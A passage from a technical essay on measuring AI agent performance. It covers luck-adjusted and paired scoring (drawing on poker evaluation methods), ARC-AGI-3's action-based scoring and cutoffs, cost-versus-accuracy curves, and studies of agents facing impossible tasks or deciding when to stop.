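The order can change when the agents face different tasks, as when a benchmark generates new instances for each test. Suppose a third agent scores 45% on a set with 40 impossible tasks and 10 forced successes. The set's floor is 10% and its ceiling is 60%, so the agent's rescaled score is 70%. It did better than the agent that scored 50%, whose rescaled score is 60%.

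The formula assumes that every agent passes all the forced successes, but an agent can fail one. On τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, it may take a forbidden action when doing nothing would have passed. If designers know which tasks are traps and which are forced successes, reporting results on the remaining tasks separately is safer.

### Giving every agent the same tasks and seeds

Luck also affects the tasks that agents can either pass or fail. To remove some of it, an evaluator can use a *paired design*, giving every agent the same instances and random seeds and then comparing the agents task by task. A seed is a number from which software generates everything random in a task, such as which door hides a key.

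Suppose the agents that scored 50% and 40%, called A and B here, had these results on the 100 tasks:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 35 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 45 |

If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for A's 10-point lead runs from about −4 to 24 points, so B could be the better agent. The paired analysis takes the difference between the agents on each task (+1, 0 or −1) and computes the uncertainty from those 100 differences. This narrows the interval to about 1.5 to 18.5 points, because the 80 ties, which include all the traps and forced successes, no longer add noise.

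Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting these paired differences and their standard errors when comparing models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Wang later showed that a paired analysis can be several times more powerful than an unpaired one.

Agents also vary from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat each task, but the repeats do not count as extra tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages each agent's three results on a task, subtracts one agent's average from the other's, and computes the standard error from the spread of these differences across tasks. An experiment in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeated each of five tasks three times, which gave five paired observations rather than fifteen. Evaluators can also resample whole tasks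 together with all their repeats, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

The standard error of the average difference depends on both the tasks and the runs:

```
standard error² = ( D² + W² / r ) / n

D = how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task
W = how much the measured difference varies between runs of one task
r = runs per agent on each task
n = number of tasks
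```

With 100 tasks, a D of 20 points and a W of 60, the standard error is 6.3 points with one run per task and 3.6 with four. Unlimited runs would still leave an error of 2 points, because the agents' strengths differ between tasks. If the evaluator can do 400 runs per agent, running 400 different tasks once each would reduce the error to 3.2 points, slightly lower than with four runs on each of 100 tasks.

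Detecting a small difference between agents takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. They calculated that an evaluator would need about nine runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

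Pairing works only if chance affects both agents in the same way. In the ten-door task, two equally sensible agents that each open two doors get different results 32% of the time when each has its own randomly placed key. If the key is in the same place for both and they open the same two doors, their results always match. But if one opens the first two doors and the other opens the last two, exactly one of them finds the key 40% of the time, so pairing makes the comparison noisier than using separate keys. Averaging over many key positions would remove this noise, so evaluators should use a new seed for each repeat and give that seed to every agent.

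Card players have long used paired designs such as duplicate bridge, in which different pairs of players play the same deals and organisers compare their scores. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, note that this removes only some of the luck, because chance events can affect more than the starting position. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, describe the same limit for poker programs that replay the same cards. Once one player folds where another continues, the rest of their games is no longer comparable. Agent runs diverge in the same way when the agents open different files or search for different words.

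### Splitting one result into decisions and luck

The changes in V* that separated bad luck from a poor choice for the Wordle player who guessed LIGHT can be written as a formula for any run. After the agent chooses an action but before it sees what happens, its best remaining chance of success is the average of V* over everything it might observe. Call this average Q. Two changes then take place at every step:

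```
decision loss = V* before the action − Q          (never negative)
luck          = V* after the observation − Q      (averages zero)
```

The decision loss is zero if the agent chose a best action. The luck averages zero because Q is itself the average of what can follow. Since V* ends at 1 or 0, adding up all the steps gives:

```
result = V* at the start − total decision losses + total luck
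```

The hard-mode Wordle player with nine possible words ending in IGHT and three guesses left has a V* of 1/3. All nine words are equally good guesses, so choosing any of them incurs no decision loss. The difference between the result and V* is therefore all luck, which is +2/3 for a win and −1/3 for a loss. Since one player in three wins, the luck averages zero.

In normal mode, the player could have won for certain by guessing FILMS. This table compares four runs, in percentage points:

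| Player | V* at the start | Decision losses | Luck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mode, right at the first guess | 33 | 0 | +67 | 100 |
| Hard mode, wrong three times | 33 | 0 | −33 | 0 |
| Normal mode, guesses LIGHT and is right | 100 | 22 | +22 | 100 |
| Normal mode, guesses LIGHT and two more IGHT words, all wrong | 100 | 72 | −28 | 0 |

Both losing players had bad luck, but only the one in normal mode made mistakes. That player lost 22 points by guessing LIGHT and 50 more by using the next guess on another IGHT word. The last guess lost no points because no better choice was left.

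Subtracting the luck from the result gives a *luck-adjusted score*, which equals V* at the start minus the decision losses. It has the same long-run average as the ordinary score but usually varies much less. In hard mode, both players have an adjusted score of exactly 33, so even one run shows that each played as well as possible. If two agents start from the same position, any difference between their adjusted scores comes entirely from their decisions.

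The luck averages zero only if the evaluator has the right probabilities. In a frozen door task, an agent that happens to search in the right order will appear lucky in every run, as would an agent that had seen the answers in its training data. Luck that stays well above zero over many different tasks therefore suggests that the agent has information that the calculation left out, or that the probabilities are wrong.

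### Luck-adjusted scores in poker

Poker researchers developed luck adjustment because good players can lose for a long time. Calculating V* for full-sized poker isn't practical, so they use an estimate of how much each position is worth. After each chance event, such as the dealing of a card, they subtract the amount by which it raised or lowered that estimate:

```
adjusted result = result − Σ (estimated value after the event
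                              − average estimated value over all possible events)
```

Suppose a player is equally likely to get good cards, with an estimated value of +4 chips, or poor cards, with a value of −4. Subtracting the value of the cards gives an adjusted result of +1 for a player who wins 5 chips with good cards and +2 for a player who loses 2 with poor cards, so the second player probably played better. If good cards are actually worth only 3 chips, the correction removes less of the noise but still averages zero. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the correction averages zero for any estimate, provided the probabilities of the chance events are correct.

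In *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009), the full result is the sum of position, skill and luck, the same three parts as in the formula for V*. The method also covers tasks with a single agent. The skill term differs slightly in poker, where it can be positive because an agent may play better than estimated.

Billings and Kan first used a tool that penalised sound play because it compared each decision with what the player would have done with every card visible. By that standard, a player with the second-best possible hand should fold whenever the opponent holds the best one, even though the player cannot know when that is. Judging an agent's individual choices against the full-information minimum in *DetourBench* would be just as unfair.

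Their replacement, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (DIVAT), compares play with the same realistic betting policy for every player. In two matches of two-player poker, Zinkevich and colleagues found that it reduced the standard deviation per hand from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets and from 5.5 to 2.0. Because the number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, the same precision took 5.7 and 7.2 times fewer hands. In the match between an expert and a program, it took about 100 adjusted hands to show that the expert was ahead, compared with about 800 unadjusted ones.

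Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, went further. Good poker players randomise some of their choices, for example by bluffing only some of the time. If the evaluator knows a program's probabilities for those choices, it can correct for them as it does for the cards. AIVAT also averages over the other cards that the program could have held. The researchers applied it to 44,852 games between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals. These are DeepStack's winnings in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per game, with 95% intervals:

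| Opponent | Unadjusted | Luck-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| All 33 professionals | 492 ± 220 | 486 ± 40 |

The overall average hardly changed, but the standard deviation fell by 85%, so the same conclusion would take 44 times fewer games. DeepStack lost chips to Lesnoy, but the adjusted result shows that it outplayed him. In a separate series of 28 tournament matches, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, an unadjusted win rate of 50%, give or take 20 points. AIVAT estimated DeepStack's chance of winning a match at 59%, give or take 1.8 points.

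The method also works for language models. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) analysed 71,439 poker hands played by 15 language-model agent configurations. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Without the correction, estimating an agent's winnings to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands.

The factor of 74 depends on an approximate confidence interval. In resampled data, that interval excluded the true average about 12% of the time after the correction, when the target was 5%. A stricter interval almost never excluded it, but with that interval the correction reduced the number of hands by a factor of only 1.37. The stricter interval must allow for the most extreme results possible, which cancels most of the gain from lower variance.

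Evaluators can introduce luck by checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard where people did this with an ordinary 95% interval, and 61% of the comparisons with no real difference still ended in a claim that there was one. Their method uses intervals designed to stay valid however often the evaluator checks. Choosing an agent's best run after seeing all the results causes a similar error.

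The estimate of each position's value can also introduce error. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned such an estimate on 10,000 poker hands and then used it to evaluate the same hands. When they tuned it to minimise variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, although poker players consider 0.1 immense and one player's winnings are another's losses. Other tunings gave "significant" evidence both that one player had won and that the same player had lost. The proof that the correction averages zero holds only if the estimate doesn't depend on the results, so evaluators should choose the estimate before they see the data.

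These large savings probably won't carry over to most agent benchmarks. Poker involves a lot of luck, and evaluators know the exact odds of every card. Designers who generate tasks at random also know the odds, so they could correct for where the key was. But nobody knows the odds that a live website will change during a run. In a frozen coding task, the environment may contain hardly any chance events to correct for, and most of the variation comes from the agent's own random choices.

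### When nobody can compute V*

For many tasks, evaluators have to use a substitute for V*. One option is to measure how much an agent learns from each question. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, tested this with a game in which a model has 30 turns to identify one of 40 cities by asking yes/no questions. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty, in bits:

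```
information gain = log₂(cities possible before) − log₂(cities possible after)
```

Identifying the city takes log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. Without step-by-step reasoning or a view of the remaining candidates, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.95 bits but won only 8% of its games. With reasoning, it gained the full 5.32 bits and won 94%. Information gain alone makes these results look similar, while win rate alone doesn't show how much information the model gained in games it lost, so it is best to report both.

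This measure also includes luck. Asking "Is it Tokyo?" at the start gains all 5.32 bits if the answer is yes and less than 0.04 bits if it is no. The expected gain is 0.17 bits, compared with one bit for a question that splits the cities in half. Averaging the gain over the possible answers, as Q does, would keep a lucky guess from being mistaken for a good question.

Even the expected gain can favour the wrong action. With nine IGHT words and one guess left, FERMS would yield 2.28 bits but couldn't win, while guessing one of the nine words would yield only 0.50 bits but win one time in nine. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) prove in *Game of Thought* that splitting the candidates evenly minimises the number of questions in the worst case, but only when the agent may ask about any group of candidates and the number of candidates is a power of two. Counting candidates also assumes that they are equally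 likely. If one city were the answer 90% of the time, it would make sense to ask about it first, even though a "no" would eliminate only one of the 40.

Another option is to compare an agent with the best possible result in a game that someone has solved. For Wordle, one could measure how far an agent's average number of guesses is above the known minimum. But an average can hide failures, as it does for the program that opens with TRACE.

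*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) compares individual moves instead. Against a perfect opponent at tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 nano chose a best move 88% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 99.5%. These figures exclude positions in which every move was equally good. This handles traps sensibly, because a player shouldn't get credit for avoiding mistakes in a lost position, where no move can make things worse.

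The remaining moves still aren't fully comparable. An agent's earlier moves affect which positions it reaches, so a cautious agent may face easier decisions. Also, a move that turns a win into a draw counts the same as one that turns a win into a loss. Measuring decision losses with V* would distinguish these two mistakes.

When exact solutions take too much computation, a search program can estimate the value of each position. Billings and Kan report that backgammon experts treat simulations by a strong program as the definitive evaluation of a position. Where no program plays that well, evaluators may fall back on results against a fixed opponent. Rada and Lisý did this for Connect Four, with ten games per model against each of two opponents. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all won every game against a random player and lost every game to a search program, so the win rates didn't separate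 the models. An opponent of intermediate strength would have been more useful.

A search program can also record an unusual but good move as a mistake. This matters less for an agent's overall adjusted score, because a correction for chance events with known odds averages zero even when the estimates are poor. But the evaluator can't reliably judge an individual decision unless the estimates at that point are accurate.

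### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Some agents write lessons from their past runs and read them before later runs. If they judge a decision only by its result, bad luck in one run can lead to a worse decision in the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 11 language models and 256 invented situations. Each involved a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%.

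In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter decided whether it succeeded. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model then saw the full log, the previous result and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run. The lesson contained no evidence about the tools beyond what was in the log and the previous result.

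After the better tool had failed by chance, the models chose as follows:

| Saved note | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| Lesson from the failure, after a three-sentence warning about judging by results | 7.5% |
| Lesson from the failure, with neutral instructions and the option to say that nothing needs to change | 3.1% |

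Under the luck formula, the failed run had no decision loss. If the better tool works 90% of the time, the starting value was 0.9 and the luck was −0.9. Switching in the next run to a tool that works 60% of the time would be a decision loss of 0.3.

Neither the failure report nor the lesson caused the switch alone. Models that saw the failure report with an irrelevant note almost always kept the better tool, and models that read the same lesson after a reported success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the lesson's advice caused the switch or whether reading about the failure twice did.

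Some of the switches may have been reasonable, since in half of the situations a failure might have been a sign of a continuing fault. In those situations, the lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 18 percentage points. The increase was about 4 points in the other half, where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Good luck did far less harm, because after the worse tool succeeded by chance, the models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

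The models also differed widely around the average. With the lesson from the failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The changes to the instructions didn't help every model. Mistral Large 4's rate went from 16.9% to 18.4% with the warning and to 15.2% with the neutral instructions. Each model wrote its own lessons, so the results don't show whether the models differ in how they write lessons or in how they read them. The experiment covers one lesson and one simple choice, and it doesn't estimate how often such situations arise in real use.

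If agents keep their memory between runs, luck in an early run can affect all the later ones, so the runs are not independent. An evaluator can clear the memory before each run or treat the whole sequence as a single observation. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) took the second approach to a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3, where language models repeatedly revised the software that ran an agent. It counted each of 27 separate series of revisions as one observation. The change in score from start to finish had a standard deviation of about 12 points across series, so the average gain would have to be at least about 6.4 points for a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

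## When is a tight budget a fair part of the test?

If a benchmark allows 20 steps, an agent that needs 25 fails. Some researchers consider efficiency part of ability, so they treat this failure as a real finding. Others think a single low cap hides what an agent can do, and that evaluators should report success over a range of budgets.

### Why some researchers charge for every try

Retrying can raise a score without any improvement in the agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from nearly 0% with no retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

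Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. They compared simple baselines with three published agents that used elaborate methods to debug or reconsider their code. One baseline reran the model whenever its code failed the example tests, a little more randomly each time. The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than this baseline, and one of the three cost over 50 times as much. Anyone who looked only at accuracy might have credited the elaborate methods with gains that plain retries also produce. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluations must control for cost, even when researchers care only about finding better designs.

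### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, applies this principle to actions. It has 135 small games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen.

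Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't use up the budget. Restarting counts as an action and returns the player only to the start of the current level, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

If actions didn't count against an agent, blind trial and error would eventually work. On the first level of one public game, a policy that acts at random wins one attempt in 355, so it would have a 94% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 attempts. ARC Prize also argues that real-world actions can carry risks, and that counting actions allows a direct comparison with people.

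For each level that an agent completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule:

```
level score = (h / a)²     (at most 1.15)

h = human baseline, in actions
a = actions the agent took
```

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

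Because of the squaring, an agent can finish a game and still score low. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes all of them with five times the baseline number of actions scores 4%. One that completes only the first level, at the human pace, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. This ranking makes sense as a measure of efficiency, but a reader who wants to know which agent can finish the game also needs the completion rate.

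The human baseline is a fairer standard than the full-information minimum that *DetourBench* uses, because it comes from first-time players and so includes the steps they took to explore. ARC Prize tested members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them had finished.

It is still a demanding standard, because a score of 100% is better than most human attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) finished the game. The baseline for each level leaves out people who never completed that level.

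### The cutoff at five times the human count

Testing a leading model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. According to the technical report, this has a negligible effect on scores, because a level completed after that point would earn less than 4%.

That reasoning covers only the level where the agent stops. Players have to complete the levels in order, so the agent also loses every later level, and those carry the most weight. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on four levels of a five-level game but needs six times as many actions on level 3, where it has to work out a new rule:

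| Level | Weight | Level score without the cutoff | Level score with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 100% | 0% |
| Whole game | | 80.6% | 20% |

The cutoff lowers this agent's score by 60 points. It would have a negligible effect on an agent that stays slow after one slow level, as the models ARC Prize tested at launch may well have done. But ARC Prize's later analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, observes that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. Such an agent could use many actions to discover a rule and then play the remaining levels quickly, and the cutoff would lower its score the most. Running the same agent with a higher cutoff would show how often this happens.

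### A level where an early choice settled the score

ARC Prize found at least one level where players couldn't tell at the start which path was shortest. An early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. Players could still complete the level, but their highest possible score was lower.

The original scoring rule made this worse. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. On a level that depended partly on luck, the second-best player had probably been lucky.

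In April 2026, ARC Prize moved the baseline to the median of the players who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels could make up for a poor result on another. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

A made-up level shows what the new baseline does. Suppose the first choice is a coin toss between a path of 10 actions and a path of 20, and ten people play perfectly after making it. If five of them are lucky, agents that also play perfectly get these scores:

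| Scoring rule | Lucky agent | Unlucky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best person (10 actions), cap of 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Median person (20 actions), cap of 115% | 115% | 100% |

Luck is now worth 15 points instead of 75, but the new baseline depends on how lucky the ten people were. For an even number of players, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players, which here is the sixth fastest. If six or more are lucky, the baseline falls to 10 actions and the unlucky agent scores 25% again. With a fair coin, that happens 38% of the time. A correction like those for poker would reduce luck's role further, but it requires an estimate of how good each position is.

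### From under 1% to 100%

Every leading model that ARC Prize tested at the launch in March 2026 scored below 1%. The scores rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Under 1% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
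| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. Smaller models still score much lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.8% in October.

Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score with each harness came from a different level of reasoning effort, but the gap remains when the effort is the same. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

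The low scores at launch and Astra's 62.7% were therefore not fixed limits. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it had plenty of actions to spare. ARC Prize reports the two harnesses separately because the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

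Other researchers had already shown how much a harness can matter. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test. Part of the gain may come from retries, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 at higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. The actions in the discarded run didn't count against the score.

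An agent can use few actions and still cost a lot of money. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize estimates that it paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore cost about 27 times as much per game as a person, even though it used fewer actions. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all 12 of the Astra runs it published cost more than that, so the reported cost is a more reliable guide than the cap.

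### Why others want a curve

A low cap can underestimate an agent that would make good use of more time, as joelbkr argues in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post by researchers at METR. The researchers had expected AI systems to stop improving after a certain number of attempts at RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the scores kept rising.

The post also questions comparisons that give people far more resources than agents. On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate research papers, people with doctorates in machine learning scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a person's time would cost hundreds of dollars per task, while agents cost a few dollars at most.

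These examples show that the comparisons were uneven, but not how much the agents would have gained from equal resources. Another of the post's examples supports its argument less well. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a language model, but several stop after two to four hours on average. A higher limit wouldn't help those agents unless they learned to keep working.

The case for larger budgets is strongest when the test is meant to measure what an agent could do for a user willing to pay. This matters for judging risk, as in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity sweeps.

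The post suggests that an evaluator could let the agent use tokens until its score levels off or, if cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task.

Kapoor and colleagues also recommend a curve, with accuracy plotted against cost, because it shows whether an agent improved or only spent more. Both sides reject a single score reported without a budget. They disagree mainly about whether an agent that needs more steps is less able.

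### Which question each measure answers

A July 2026 note by METR sets out the measures that an evaluator can take from such curves. They can rank the same agents differently. Suppose two agents and a person have these success rates:

| Spending per task | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| $10 | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| $100 | 45% | 80% | 60% |

Agent A looks twice as good as B at $1 and much worse at $100. Each of METR's measures answers a different question about them:

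| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent does more with $1? | Score at a fixed budget | A, by 40% to 20% |
| How good does each agent get before more money stops helping? | Score at the plateau | A reaches 45%; B is still improving at $100 |
| How much does a 50% success rate cost? | Spending at a fixed score | $10 for B; A doesn't get there |
| How much does extra money help? | Returns to spending | From $10 to $100, B gains 30 points and A gains none |
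| How far can spending rise before a person does better for the same money? | Expenditure horizon | Between $10 and $100 for A; beyond $100 for B |

A benchmark with one low cap answers only the first question. METR considers that enough if scores level off early, since a larger budget would then change little. A low cap can also be useful when stronger agents would all pass with a larger one. METR cites a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute that needed a cap of 2.5 million tokens because success rates were otherwise too high to estimate a time horizon.

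### Tasks made impossible on purpose

A full trap is a flaw in a test of whether agents can do a task, but it can be useful for testing whether they notice that they can't. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built such tasks automatically with their method, FeasiGen. They ran three models on tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. This turned 1,036 solvable tasks into ones meant to be impossible.

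The researchers told each model to judge whether the task was feasible and to reply STOP if it wasn't. The best of the nine models, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, did so on 73.9%. Continuing until failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

Agents did much better when one model planned the work and another carried it out. The best pair continued on only 2.6% of the tasks. But an agent that always stopped would score a perfect 0%, so readers also need to see results on solvable tasks. *AgentAbstain* allows this comparison because its tasks are paired.

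The 2.6% may even be too low. Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and found that 15, about 5%, were still solvable with the remaining tools. An agent with perfect judgment would therefore continue on about 5% of the whole set, so the pair that continued on 2.6% probably gave up on some tasks it could have done.

Agents also completed some of the tasks that were meant to be impossible. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had answered directly without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that the models may have memorised answers from the public benchmarks. Scoring errors may also explain some cases, since some of the tasks come from τ-bench, where an agent can pass certain tasks by doing nothing. Removing a tool makes a task impossible only if the agent can neither get the answer nor pass the scoring without it.

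### Stopping too early and persisting too long

FeasiGen's models had to judge feasibility before starting, but an agent can often find out that it is stuck only by trying. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested this situation on 102 software repair tasks. The researchers added faults to the agent's working environment, such as source files that it had no permission to change. Some faults needed outside help, while others disappeared when the agent tried again, so it was wrong either to give up every time or to never give up.

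For each lasting fault, Chen and colleagues defined the evidence an agent needed before concluding it was stuck. An error message alone wasn't enough. If a package was missing, for example, the agent also had to try to install it and fail. Stopping before that point counted as too early, and continuing long after it counted as too late.

The study covered eight models and 19,371 runs, each with a budget of 80 steps. By about step 7.5, agents usually had enough evidence of a fault that needed outside help. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% of these runs used all 80 steps.

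This test needed a generous budget. With a limit of ten steps, an agent that stopped at step 9 would have looked much like one that would have continued for another 70. A limit of 80 steps made the difference visible and rarely interfered with ordinary work, since 98.5% of the runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished in time.

The researchers then gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. This reduced the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents could already end a run by reporting that they hadn't been able to verify their work, so the earlier persistence wasn't caused by having no way to stop. Some of it may have come from uncertainty about whether stopping was acceptable.

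The effect varied widely by model. With the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up the budget on these faults, even without the tool.

The tool also made some agents stop too early. In ten runs with temporary faults, the agent asked for help without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. On a benchmark with only lasting faults, the tool would have looked like a pure improvement.

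### Conditions for a fair limit

A tight budget is fair if it matches the claim being made, and if the agent knows about it and can succeed within it using the information it has. The results should also show why each run ended.

METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, since this can change their strategy. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fully do this, because the prompt in its technical report tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't mention that actions count toward the score or that there is a cutoff. People got the same prompt, which makes the comparison more even, but they had some reason to be quick because they earned $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session.

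To check that a budget is achievable, designers need someone to try the task with only the information the agent gets. ARC-AGI-3 has good evidence of this kind because people completed every game the first time they saw it. If a task is deliberately impossible, the agent must be able to discover this and have an accepted way to report it.

The right limit also depends on the claim. A $3 cap tests what an agent can achieve for $3, so failing under it doesn't show that the agent is incapable of the task. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between someone choosing a product, who needs to know the cost in dollars even though prices change, and a researcher comparing models over several years, who needs a more stable unit, such as computing power. ARC-AGI-3's action count suits a claim about how much experience an agent needs to learn a new game, but is a poor measure of what the agent costs to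 run.

A low score on an ARC-AGI-3 game could come from slow play, from the cutoff, or from an agent that never understood the game. ARC Prize publishes replays, so readers can find out which, but only by checking the games one by one. If ARC Prize also reported how many levels ended at the cutoff, readers could see right away how often the limit affected the score.
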